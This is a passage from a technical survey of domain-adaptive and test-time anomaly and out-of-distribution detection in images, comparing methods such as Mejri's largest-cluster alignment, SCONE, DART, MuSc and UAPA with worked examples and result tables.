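2. K-means divides the vectors into $K$ clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
3. The method treats the largest cluster, $\mathcal{C}$, as normal and ignores CLIP's features from then on.
4. A separate ResNet-50, $f$, learns to give the images in $\mathcal{C}$ features similar to those of the normal source images.

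Two losses train the ResNet-50. The first, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}$, is the Deep SVDD loss, here the average squared distance of the source images from a centre, their mean feature. The second is a contrastive loss. For a source image $x_i^s$ and a target image $x_j^t$ from the largest cluster, it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x_i^s),\, f(x_j^t))/\tau}}{\sum_{p \notin \mathcal{C}} e^{\cos(f(x_i^s),\, f(x_p^t))/\tau}} ,$$

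with $\tau = 0.07$. The total loss adds the average of $\ell_{i,j}$ over all such pairs to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}$, with equal weights. Raising the cosine similarity of one pair by 0.07 lowers that pair's loss by 1.

The sum in the denominator covers only target images outside the largest cluster. The loss therefore pulls the largest cluster towards the source and pushes away all other target images, including normal images in smaller clusters, as if they were anomalies.

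After training, the detector scores a new image by the distance of its ResNet-50 features from the centre. It no longer needs CLIP, the clustering or the target set.

The theory behind the method limits false alarms but not missed anomalies. Mejri and colleagues rewrite the upper bound using normal source images and the selected target images, but they count errors only on normal images. A detector that accepts every image therefore has no counted errors in either domain.

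### When the largest cluster is normal

Suppose the target set has 1,000 images, of which 100 are anomalous. The result depends on how the encoder groups them:

| How the images group | Largest cluster | Normal share of that cluster | Normal images outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images form one group | 880 normal, 20 anomalous | 98% | 20 of 900 |
| Normal images split into groups of 400, 300 and 200, and the anomalies form a fourth | 400 normal | 100% | 500 of 900 |
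| Normal images split into ten groups of 90, and the anomalies form an eleventh | 100 anomalous | 0% | 900 of 900 |

In the first case, the method works as intended, except that it pulls 20 anomalies towards the source and pushes 20 normal images away.

The normal images could split into three groups if the object appears in three poses. The largest cluster then contains only normal images, but they all show the same pose. Of the 600 images that the loss pushes away, 500 are normal, so the detector may learn to reject the other two poses.

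The method works only if the largest normal cluster is bigger than the largest anomalous one, so it can fail even when anomalies are rare. Suppose the target set has 900 normal images split evenly into groups and 100 anomalies in a single cluster. The condition then holds only for eight normal groups or fewer. With ten, each normal group has just 90 images, so the method aligns the anomalies with the source and pushes every normal image away. A worn tool that causes the same scratch on many parts could produce such a cluster of anomalies.

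Looking at ten images from the largest cluster would expose this last failure but not the missing poses, because in that case all ten images would be normal.

In practice, the method clusters far fewer images at a time. Its pseudo-code in Mejri's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Type-Agnostic and Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, runs K-means again on every training batch. If a batch has 256 target images, about 26 are anomalous, and with $K = 10$ the average cluster also has about 26 images. The largest cluster may therefore contain only a small part of the normal images, but that part can change from batch to batch.

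### What each component adds

The main tests use VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings of objects and the target images are photographs. In each test, one of the 12 object classes counts as normal and the other 11 as anomalous. The unlabelled target set is 10% anomalous by design. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 12 choices of normal class.

| Training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
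| Source images only | 62.8 |
| Align all target images | 64.3 |
| Align the largest cluster, using the ResNet-50's own features for clustering | 68.5 |
| Align the largest cluster, using CLIP features for clustering | 75.5 |

Direct alignment raised the average by only 1.5 points, so the two-fold curse limited the gain here without lowering the average. Selecting the largest cluster added 4.1 points, and using CLIP to find the cluster added 7.1 more. The first step probably changes the loss as well as the selection, because the contrastive loss requires images outside the chosen cluster to push away.

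The 75.5% result is better than those of the few-shot methods tested on VisDA, but about six points below that of a detector trained with target labels. Results differed widely between classes. Ten of the 12 classes improved, including motorcycles, which rose from 69.5% to 91.2%, but cars fell from 78.7% to 62.8% and trucks from 62.1% to 57.8%. Cars and trucks look alike, so images of one may have joined the other's largest cluster and been counted as normal.

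Mejri also tried other encoders for the clustering step. CLIPSeg, a version of CLIP for outlining objects, scored 76.9%, and SigLIP, another image-text model, scored 72.6%. DINOv2 scored 65.7%, lower than the ResNet-50's own features. Mejri suggests that DINOv2 may capture whole objects less well. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Bhuyan's CIFAR-10 results, where DINOv2 recognised new classes better than CLIP. Another possible reason is that DINOv2 separates images by pose or background, which would split the normal images as in the example above.

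The benefit of adaptation depends largely on how weak the trained encoder is without it. When Mejri replaced the ResNet-50 with a trainable CLIP encoder, adaptation raised the score from 81.9% to 85.9%. Without adaptation, the CLIP encoder still beat the adapted ResNet-50 by more than six points.

The training objective also affects performance. Mejri and colleagues replaced Deep SVDD with mean-shifted contrastive learning, which compares altered copies of images relative to the average normal feature and scores new images by their nearest neighbours. It scored 72.9% after training on source images and 81.1% with adaptation. This 8.2-point gain suggests that adaptation can help more than one type of detector.

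### Choosing the loss and the number of clusters

Two older alignment losses also work with the selected images. Adversarial alignment trains one network to predict an image's domain and trains the encoder to produce features that make this prediction difficult. The other loss trains the encoder to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between two sets of features. The table below also includes the datasets Office31, which has photographs from Amazon and from a webcam, and Office-Home, which has product photographs and clip art.

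| Source and target | Source only, AUROC (%) | Adversarial (%) | MMD (%) | Contrastive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings to photographs | 62.8 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Amazon to webcam | 72.6 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 67.7 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Clip art to products | 77.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 90.5 |
| Products to clip art | 63.9 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |

Contrastive alignment was best in every test, by 2.4 to 7.1 points. One likely reason is that it also uses the images outside the largest cluster, whereas the other two losses, in their standard forms, only pull groups together. On VisDA, however, even the adversarial loss gained nine points, compared with 1.5 for direct alignment, so selecting the right images seems to matter more than which loss is used.

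Small differences in this table are unreliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the contrastive method scores 75.5% from products to clip art with apparently the same settings, 4.6 points higher than in this table. That gap is larger than the contrastive loss's lead in four of the five tests.

On VisDA, AUROC was highest, at about 75–76%, with 8 to 10 clusters and fell gradually with fewer. This is surprising given the worked example, since more clusters leave more normal images outside the largest one. Mejri and colleagues suggest that a small number of clusters doesn't capture the characteristics of the normal class. With fewer clusters, each one covers more varied images, so the largest may include more anomalies, which could do more harm than leaving out some normal images.

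The experiments used 10 clusters for VisDA, 5 for PACS and 2 for the Office collections. An operator would have to choose this number without target labels, so the published results may be better than the operator would get.

To test the assumption that anomalies are rare, Mejri and colleagues raised their share of the target set from 10% to 90%, with aeroplanes as the normal class. AUROC fell gradually at first, then both AUROC and clustering accuracy dropped sharply once anomalies exceeded half the set. The share at which the method fails depends on how the anomalies cluster, so 50% isn't a general limit. If 600 anomalies were split evenly among 11 classes and each class formed its own cluster of about 55, a single cluster of 400 aeroplanes would still be the largest. If the anomalies all looked alike, the method could fail far below 50%, as in the example with ten normal groups.

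### Whole objects and small defects

All these tests involve detecting the wrong kind of object, such as a bus instead of a horse. A cracked blade and an intact one are the same kind of object, and their whole-image feature vectors may hardly differ. The cracked blade would then fall into the same cluster as the intact ones, and the method would align it with the source. Mejri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using features of smaller image regions to detect fine defects.

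Even with whole objects, the adapted detector makes many mistakes when it has to label each image normal or anomalous. Mejri reports a balanced accuracy of 69.4% on VisDA, up from 60.4% without adaptation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of normal and anomalous images classified correctly, so the detector still gets about three in ten wrong when both classes count equally. The thesis attributes the remaining overlap between normal and anomalous scores to clustering errors and calls for a way to filter them out.

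In July 2025, Mejri wrote that an extension to fine industrial defects was in preparation and that early results were promising. The extension was tested on artificial shifts because, according to the thesis, there was a lack of datasets combining fine defects with a change of domain. AeBAD-S and MVTec AD 2 both contain such images and would allow a more realistic test.

Other researchers have treated contaminated training sets as a separate problem. In *Towards Real Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Via Confident Meta-Learning*, Aqeel, Sharifi and colleagues (2025) train industrial detectors on image sets that include defects. They report consistent gains on three industrial datasets and find that their method is not very sensitive to anomalies in the training data. It could help with unlabelled defects in a target set, but it does not align one domain with another.

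### Target sets with unknown classes

Adaptation is easier when the source has several labelled classes. In open-set domain adaptation, the unlabelled target set contains known classes in a new style and classes the source lacks. In *Your Data Is Not Perfect*, Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024) give the example of a source with cartoons of cars, cats and dogs and a target that also includes frogs. They warn that forcing the two domains to match could cause "catastrophic misalignment", for instance by aligning frogs with cats or dogs.

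Their method, UASA, first trains a classifier on the source and uses its weight vector for each class as a prototype representing that class. It then compares each target image with every prototype and every other target image, and converts the similarities into probabilities. Training lowers the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. An image somewhat closer to the "cat" prototype than to anything else therefore moves closer still. A frog image can instead move towards other frog images, which direct alignment with the source would not allow.

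UASA also sets a separate threshold for each target image, because some unknown classes resemble known ones much more than others do. A further step groups similar target images so that common classes don't dominate training. Fang and colleagues report that, in representative cases on DomainNet, a large collection of images in several styles, UASA outperformed all the methods they compared it with by 9.06%.

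A one-class detector can't use UASA as it stands, because, as with TSA, a classifier with only one source class learns nothing.

### Learning from images collected in deployment

A deployed classifier receives a mixture of familiar images, known classes under new conditions, and unknown classes. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe this "wild" data as a mixture of the three:

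$$P_{\text{wild}} = \pi_1 P_{\text{familiar}} + \pi_2 P_{\text{shifted}} + \pi_3 P_{\text{unknown}} ,$$

where the shares $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ add up to 1. Their method, SCONE, tries to classify the domain-shifted images correctly and reject the unknown ones, without knowing which is which.

SCONE builds on WOODS, a method that assumes the wild data has no domain shift. Both use the energy of an image, computed from the classifier's raw scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$:

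$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)} .$$

Class scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5, and scores of −3 and −3 give about +2.3. The detector rejects images with positive energy. WOODS trains the network to reject as many wild images as possible while accepting nearly all the labelled ones and still classifying them correctly. If the wild images include familiar objects under new conditions, WOODS trains the network to reject those along with the unknown classes. Direct alignment can make the opposite mistake and lead the detector to accept anomalies.

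SCONE adds a margin. It requires nearly all labelled images to have an energy below a negative value $\eta$, such as −10, while the rejection boundary stays at 0:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{E(\tilde{x}_i) \le 0\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{E(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le \alpha .$$

Here the $\tilde{x}_i$ are wild images, the $x_j$ are labelled ones, and $\alpha$ is 5%. Another constraint limits classification errors, and training replaces the yes-or-no counts with smooth functions. A noisy image of a car usually has features close to those of a clean one, so lowering the clean image's energy to −10 also lowers the noisy image's energy and helps keep it below 0.

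Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Half of the wild images were noisy images of known classes, and 10% were house numbers from SVHN, which served as the unknown class. FPR95 below is the share of unknown images accepted as known, with the threshold set on clean images of known classes.

| Training | Accuracy on noisy images (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, energy score | 75.1 | 35.6 |
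| WOODS | 52.8 | 2.1 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -10$ | 84.7 | 10.9 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -50$ | 84.6 | 19.2 |

Compared with training without wild data, WOODS lowered accuracy on noisy images by 22 points, though it rejected almost all unknown images. SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images by nearly ten points but accepted more unknown images than WOODS. With 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE again had higher accuracy on noisy images than WOODS (65.3% versus 44.5%) but also a higher FPR95 (27.1% versus 10.5%).

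SCONE's advantage in detection also depends on the type of unknown image. When cropped LSUN scenes replaced house numbers, its FPR95 was 10.2%, slightly worse than the 8.3% of the energy score without any wild data. In each test, the wild data included the same type of unknown image used in testing, so the results don't show how SCONE performs on a type missing from the wild data.

The experiments measure whether the classifier labels noisy images correctly, but not how many of them the detector rejects. Full-spectrum evaluation would count those rejections as errors. Bai and colleagues do plot the energies of clean and noisy images, which overlap more with SCONE than with WOODS.

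Their theory doesn't settle the question either. It proves that a large enough margin makes the detector accept every domain-shifted image whose features are close to those of a labelled one. But the proof uses a two-class model whose scores are always opposite, $a$ and $-a$. Since $e^{a} + e^{-a}$ is never less than 2, the energy is always negative, so this model accepts unknown images as well. The proof does show that the margin helps classify shifted images correctly, as it did in the experiments.

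## Adaptation while the detector is running

Test-time adaptation does not need a target set collected in advance. The detector adjusts to the same unlabelled images that it is scoring, so it can follow lighting that changes during a shift. (GNL's feature matching also runs at test time, but it keeps nothing from one test image to the next.)

A detector that updates itself using earlier images has a feedback problem, because each decision changes what it later treats as normal. Suppose it accepts images within a distance of 2 from a centre that starts at 0, and moves the centre a fifth of the way towards each image it accepts. A lightly scratched part at 1.9 passes, and the centre moves to 0.38. A deeper scratch at 2.3 is now 1.92 from the centre, so it passes too. Conversely, if new lighting puts every undamaged part more than 2 from the centre, the detector rejects them all and never adjusts.

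### Two moving prototypes

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupted images of known and unknown classes stay largely separable along the line joining the two groups' average features, although this line moves when the corruption changes. Their March 2026 method, DART, estimates the line from a stream of image batches. At several layers of a frozen classifier, it keeps two prototypes, which are running averages of the features it treats as known and unknown.

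For the first batch, DART scores images by MSP, the classifier's top-class probability. Otsu's method then picks the threshold that maximises the variance between the two resulting groups, and the groups' average features become the first prototypes. DART handles each later batch in four steps:

1. It measures each image's distances $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{unknown}}$ from the previous prototypes, and computes $r = d_{\text{unknown}}/(d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{unknown}})$. A high $r$ means that the image looks known.
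2. Otsu's method splits the batch into two groups by $r$.
3. DART drops images unusually far from their assigned prototype, using a standard outlier rule.
4. It averages the remaining features $\hat p_t$ in each group and updates that group's prototype: $p_t = 0.8\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,\hat p_t$.

The final score averages $r$ over the layers, because noise does more damage in late layers and blur in early ones.

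For example, let features be points on a line, with the known prototype at 0 and the unknown prototype at 10. A batch contains known images at 1 and 3 and unknown images at 5 and 11. Their values of $r$ are 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.08. Otsu's method groups the first three together, so DART wrongly treats the image at 5 as known. The table compares the resulting update with the correct one.

| Assignment of the image at 5 | Group averages | Updated prototypes | $r$ for an identical image in the next batch |
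|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (correct) | 2 and 8 | 0.4 and 9.6 | 0.50 |
| Known (wrong) | 3 and 11 | 0.6 and 10.2 | 0.54 |

The wrong assignment makes an identical image look more familiar to the detector. If the same batch kept arriving, the prototypes would settle at 3 and 11, and the image's $r$ would rise to 0.75.

Errors don't always build up like this. In one test, the cosine similarity between DART's line and the true one rose quickly and stayed above 0.9 in later batches. But a bad start can swap the two prototypes, and later updates then preserve the swap. To correct this, DART makes a new estimate of the known prototype from MSP every tenth batch. It swaps the two prototypes if the known one is more than twice as far from this estimate as the unknown one and has a lower cosine similarity to it. This check raised average AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 77.7%.

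The main tests used ImageNet and CIFAR-100 as known classes, each with five sets of unknown images. Lee, Yang and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption at the highest severity to both known and unknown images, and put 100 known and 100 unknown images in every batch. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in per cent.

| Detector | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean |
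|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.8 / 71.6 | 86.9 / 44.6 | 61.6 / 89.2 | 75.3 / 80.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 37.8 / 95.6 | 75.9 / 84.8 | 65.4 / 87.2 | 81.2 / 71.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 50.7 / 95.8 | 91.0 / 46.3 | 64.7 / 86.4 | 82.5 / 67.9 |
| ODIN, which slightly alters each image before scoring it | 80.0 / 59.3 | 81.9 / 60.8 | 64.5 / 85.1 | 69.5 / 81.1 |
| OODD, which updates a store of unknown features | 73.7 / 67.6 | 86.9 / 74.3 | 83.6 / 54.4 | 91.9 / 33.2 |
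| DART | 89.1 / 19.2 | 96.1 / 16.0 | 77.7 / 52.7 | 89.8 / 33.1 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC of the fixed detectors on clean ImageNet but fell to chance under corruption. DART beat ODIN, the best fixed detector on corrupted ImageNet, by nine points of AUROC. OODD, which also adapts, beat DART by six points on corrupted CIFAR-100. DART also works with a frozen CLIP, using MCM to split the first batch. On corrupted ImageNet, this combination scored 96.3%, compared with 81.4% for MCM alone.

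DART's averages may hide complete failures. On three of the five corrupted ImageNet tests, its AUROC was about 93% and its FPR95 about 8%. Near-perfect detection under 14 corruptions and a reversed ranking under the fifteenth would give almost the same averages. The researchers also computed both metrics within each batch before averaging, so the results don't show whether one threshold would work for the whole stream.

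### Comparing images within a batch

MuSc, from January 2024, compares unlabelled images with one another and carries nothing forward, so a mistake in one batch can't affect the next. If new lighting adds the same vector $b$ to every patch feature, the comparison cancels it:

$$(p_i + b) - (p_j + b) = p_i - p_j .$$

This would remove the offset of 3 in the first worked example.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MuSc*, take patch features from a frozen CLIP encoder and average them over neighbourhoods of three sizes. For a patch $p$, each other image $I_j$ supplies the distance to its most similar patch:

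$$a_j(p) = \min_n \lVert p - p_{j,n} \rVert .$$

The patch's score is the average of the lowest 30% of these distances. An image's score is its highest patch score, which a final step blends with the scores of similar images.

Suppose there are ten other images. A defect-free patch with an uncommon grain is at distance 1 from three of them and 5 from the rest, so it scores 1. Averaging all ten distances would give 3.8. A scratch at distance 1 from one image and 7 from the rest scores 5. But if three of the ten images have the same scratch, it also scores 1. MuSc can therefore miss a repeated defect even when it appears in well under half the images, a weakness it shares with the largest-cluster method.

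Without any normal reference images, MuSc achieved an AUROC of 97.8% on MVTec AD and 92.8% on VisA. Splitting each MVTec AD test set into three groups of 14 to 56 images lowered the MVTec AD result only to 96.7%. Neither dataset has a deliberate shift. On MVTec AD 2, lighting varies between images, so there is no single offset to cancel. MuSc did better on this dataset with SPARC's correction. A successor, *MuSc-V2* (2025), extends mutual scoring to 3D data and adds steps to reduce false detections.

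Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, use the batch average instead of pairwise comparisons. Their simplest score is

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature in the batch. Adding $b$ to every image leaves the score unchanged. The score relies on most images being normal. If a share $q$ of the batch consists of identical anomalies and the rest of identical normal images, then with one feature, a normal image scores $q/(1-q)$ and an anomaly $(1-q)/q$. At 10% anomalies, the scores are 0.11 and 9. At 60%, they are 1.5 and 0.67, so the ranking is reversed.

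Their full method, adaptive centred representations, uses this normalisation throughout a network. Training covers many tasks, each with a different normal class and 20% of its images from other classes, so the network learns to map whichever class is in the majority to a common centre. This requires many related sets of normal images, which a factory with one product may not have.

After training on clean CIFAR-100, a version with a Deep SVDD loss scored 87.7% on noisy images when 1% were anomalies and 85.6% when 20% were. A CLIP detector scored about 82%, and a detector without adaptation about 50%. Batch statistics alone were not enough, since switching a pretrained ResNet-152 from training statistics to batch statistics lowered its score at 1% anomalies from 75.6% to 62.5%.

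### Updating the network itself

TENT (2020) adapts a classifier by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. This can help the classifier recognize a dog in a noisy picture. But when an object is unknown, raising the top probability from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the object look known.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on a stream made up equally of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and corrupted images of house numbers. This setting, in which the stream contains unknown classes, is called open-set test-time adaptation.

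| Method | Accuracy on known classes (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| TENT | 79.1 | 67.8 | 95.8 |
| OSTTA | 84.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.2 | 37.3 |
| UAPA | 84.5 | 96.2 | 13.6 |

*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das et al., 2023) introduces OSTTA, which is designed to filter out wrong predictions and unknown classes before updating. It improved accuracy, but its AUROC was still below that of the unadapted classifier.

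UniEnt uses the suspected unknown images instead of discarding them. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measure how similar each image's features are to the nearest class prototype and fit two bell curves to the results, one for known images and one for unknown. They take these features from the original network, so the sorting doesn't drift as the adapted weights change. Training then minimises

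$$\mathcal{L} = \bar H_{\text{known}} - \lambda_1 \bar H_{\text{unknown}} - \lambda_2 H(\bar p),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of a group and $\bar p$ is the batch's average prediction. The network becomes more confident about the first group and less confident about the second. The last term discourages it from giving every image the same class.

UAPA, Hu and colleagues' November 2026 method, adds a second sorting score based on the adapting classifier's uncertainty. It also keeps a prototype for each known class, pulls suspected known images towards their prototype and pushes suspected unknown images away from all the prototypes.

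For road scenes, Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, break the feedback loop by returning to the original weights after every image. Their first stage estimates the probability $P$ that an image comes from a new domain, by comparing its feature statistics with those from training. It then mixes the two sets of statistics:

$$\hat\mu = P\,\mu_{\text{image}} + (1-P)\,\mu_{\text{training}} .$$

If the training mean is 10 and the image mean is 20, the method uses 18 when $P = 0.8$ and 11 when $P = 0.1$. The second stage fits two bell curves to the pixels' anomaly scores, labels only the pixels it can assign confidently, and updates the network's last block once. This update includes "anomalous" as an extra class, so it doesn't force strange objects into known categories.

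The researchers added ATTA to PEBAL, a detector trained with examples of unknown objects, and tested the combination on 30 street scenes with inserted objects. The corrupted versions of these scenes have smog, altered colours and blur. Average precision summarises, across thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous.

| Adaptation of PEBAL | Clean, AUROC (%) | Clean, average precision (%) | Corrupted, AUROC (%) | Corrupted, average precision (%) |
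|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 92.1 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| Each image's own statistics | 99.3 | 86.5 | 99.0 | 82.0 |
| TENT | 99.0 | 82.4 | 98.9 | 81.4 |
| ATTA | 99.7 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 87.1 |

Replacing the statistics recovered nearly all the lost AUROC but lowered precision on clean images. ATTA avoided this loss of precision. The researchers chose ATTA's settings on the corrupted scenes, which gives it an advantage on those scenes. With the same settings, it raised PEBAL's AUROC from 87.6% to 92.1% on 60 real photographs of road hazards.

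Keeping anomalies out of the updates doesn't guarantee better detection. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of time series rather than images, used the true labels to update detectors only on normal data. Detection didn't reliably improve, even when the detectors became better at reconstructing that data.

### When the assumptions fail

The methods need different things from the stream:

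| Method | Images needed together | Anomalies | Change in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | A batch, 200 in the main tests | Enough of both groups to estimate two averages | Shared by known and unknown images |
| MuSc | A batch, at least 14 in the tests | No defect repeated in about 30% of the other images | Shared within the batch |
| Adaptive centred representations | A batch | A minority | Shared within the batch |
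| UniEnt and UAPA | A batch, 100 in UAPA's tests | Separable from known classes by the sorting scores | Gradual or sudden, but errors stay in the weights |
| ATTA | One image | Separable from other pixels by score | Can differ for every image |

The anomaly rate, or the share of unknown images in a batch, matters most for DART. With ImageNet as the known set and iNaturalist as the unknown one, DART's AUROC stayed between 93.9% and 97.0% at anomaly rates of 20–80%, but fell to 70.3% at 10%. Otsu's method always splits a batch into two groups, so it would still produce an "unknown" group if the batch had no unknown images.

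When adaptation started with five balanced batches and moved the prototypes by only 5% per batch, the score rose to 96.2% with 10% unknown images and was 89.2% with 1%. However, an operator can't arrange balanced batches without knowing which images are unknown. After a sudden change, the slower update also needs about 44 batches to move the prototypes 89% of the way to the new averages, compared with ten at the normal setting.

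Single images are also difficult for DART. Lee, Yang and colleagues initialised it with 20 images, half of them unknown, and then gave it one image at a time. AUROC was 93.7% on iNaturalist, close to the 95.3% with full batches, but on Places it fell from 96.3% to 68.7%. Some of the drop may come from the metric, because they computed the single-image AUROC over the whole stream instead of within batches.

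The mix of classes affects both DART and UAPA. DART scored at least 91% when the unknown images came from two collections, but 68.1% when they came from five, since one prototype has to represent them all. UAPA's 96.2% depended on house numbers looking nothing like CIFAR-10 objects. When Hu and colleagues treated a fifth of the CIFAR classes as unknown, UAPA scored 64.3%, only 1.4 points above the next-best method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, UAPA with a vision transformer scored 52.7% when each batch contained a single class and 52.9% when batches were mixed, so the class mix within batches can't explain the poor result.

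DART's worst failure came when known and unknown images had different amounts of noise. With severe noise on the known images and mild noise on the unknown ones, its AUROC was 0.29%, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Lee, Yang and colleagues suspect that the check for swapped prototypes did not correct this because the noisy known images had lower MSP than the clearer unknown ones. They consider such a difference in noise unlikely when all images come from the same environment. But fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so an unfamiliar object close to the camera could look clearer than familiar ones further away.

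## Zero-shot, few-shot and unsupervised detectors on the same tests

The methods described so far use very different amounts of target data, but their results mostly come from different datasets, so they don't show how much the extra data improves accuracy. Mejri and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, testing frozen encoders, few-shot methods and their own unsupervised method on the same shift, from computer renderings to photographs.

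### From renderings to photographs

In this VisDA test, each of the 12 object classes serves in turn as the normal class. The few-shot methods receive 100 target photographs labelled as normal, and the unsupervised method receives only unlabelled target photographs. An "oracle" adapts with target labels. The last column below shows how far each method closes the gap between training on renderings alone and the oracle, as a percentage. For frozen CLIP, this is $(72.08 - 62.84)/(81.65 - 62.84)$, or 49%.

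| Detector | Target photographs used | Average AUROC (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ResNet-50 | None | 53.5 | −50 |
| ResNet-50 trained on renderings | None | 62.8 | 0 |
| MsRA | 100 normal | 67.3 | 24 |
| Mejri and colleagues' few-shot version | 100 normal | 71.9 | 48 |
| Frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 72.1 | 49 |
| Unsupervised adaptation | Unlabelled set | 75.5 | 68 |
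| Oracle | Labelled set | 81.7 | 100 |

Frozen CLIP did as well without any target photographs as the better few-shot method did with 100. It used only CLIP's image encoder, not the class names that MCM relies on. The unsupervised method beat MsRA, the best earlier few-shot method, by 8.3 points. (The paper puts the improvement at over 10%, which is true only as a proportion of MsRA's score.)

Mejri and colleagues conclude that pretrained encoders remain vulnerable to domain shift and that models trained for adaptation are still necessary. The VisDA results alone can't establish the vulnerability, because the comparison doesn't include the same frozen encoder's score with photographs as both source and target. CLIP's 72.1% could partly reflect classes that are hard to tell apart in any domain. Better evidence comes from tests that change only the imaging conditions, such as the contrast changes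 that lowered a DINOv3 detector's score on VisA by 28 points. Whether adaptation is necessary depends on how reliable the adapted models' lead over frozen CLIP is.

### Frozen CLIP class by class

| Normal class | Trained on renderings (%) | Few-shot version (%) | Frozen CLIP (%) | Unsupervised (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 67.7 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Bicycle | 65.1 | 74.6 | 90.3 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
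| Bus | 66.0 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 82.2 | 72.2 |
| Car | 78.7 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Horse | 67.2 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 88.7 |
| Knife | 62.4 | 71.5 | 95.3 | 68.8 | 78.9 |
| Motorcycle | 69.5 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 91.2 | 83.5 |
| Person | 42.1 | 51.2 | 56.3 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Plant | 57.8 | 71.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 | 82.6 |
| Skateboard | 60.7 | 63.2 | 91.5 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Train | 54.8 | 60.6 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 85.1 |
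| Truck | 62.1 | 73.7 | 45.1 | 57.8 | 78.9 |

Frozen CLIP beats the unsupervised method on five classes: bicycles, cars, knives, plants and skateboards. It beats even the oracle on all of these except cars. The unsupervised method leads by 3.5 points on average, mostly because it is 40 points ahead on buses. Without buses, its lead falls to about 0.15 points.

Leaving out knives instead widens the unsupervised method's lead over frozen CLIP from 3.5 to 6.2 points. The unsupervised method wins on seven of the 12 classes, so it may well be better on average. But the difference varies so much between classes that the standard error of the 3.5-point lead is about 5 points, and frozen CLIP could easily come out ahead on a different set of 12 classes.

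Most of CLIP's failures involve buses, cars, trains and trucks. On these four classes, it averages 52.3%, compared with 68.2% for the unsupervised method. On the other eight, CLIP is ahead, with 82.0% against 79.2%. This grouping is based on the scores themselves, so it doesn't predict how CLIP would do on other vehicles.

The resemblance between these vehicles can't explain scores as low as CLIP's 42.3% on buses. Suppose CLIP couldn't distinguish buses from cars, trains or trucks but separated them perfectly from the other eight classes. With equal numbers of photographs per class, its AUROC would be $(3 \times 50 + 8 \times 100)/11$, or 86%. A score below 50% means that, in CLIP's features, photographs of buses tend to be less similar to rendered buses than photographs of other things are. The frozen ResNet-50 has the same problem more severely, averaging 29.3% on the four vehicle classes.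 Features with no information about vehicles would score about 50%, so these features must contain a strong signal that the detector uses in the wrong direction.

The oracle isn't a true upper limit either. The unsupervised method beats it on buses and motorcycles, and the detector trained only on renderings beats it by ten points on cars. So the shares of the gap in the first table are useful for comparing averages but mean little for a single class.

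The unsupervised method also uses the same frozen CLIP model to choose the photographs it treats as normal. Without this guidance, it averaged 68.5%, below frozen CLIP's 72.1%. The comparison is therefore between CLIP alone and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's guidance, and CLIP's performance doesn't always carry over to the ResNet-50. CLIP's features separate knives from everything else with an AUROC of 95.3%, but the ResNet-50 trained with their guidance reaches only 68.8%.

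### Changing the scoring rule

The frozen encoders' scores depend on how the detector measures distance. Deep SVDD uses the distance from a centre. Mejri and colleagues also tried the approach of Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, which compares an image with its nearest normal neighbours and looks only at the direction of the feature vectors:

$$s(x) = \sum_{y \in N_k(x)} \left[1 - \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(y)\big)\right].$$

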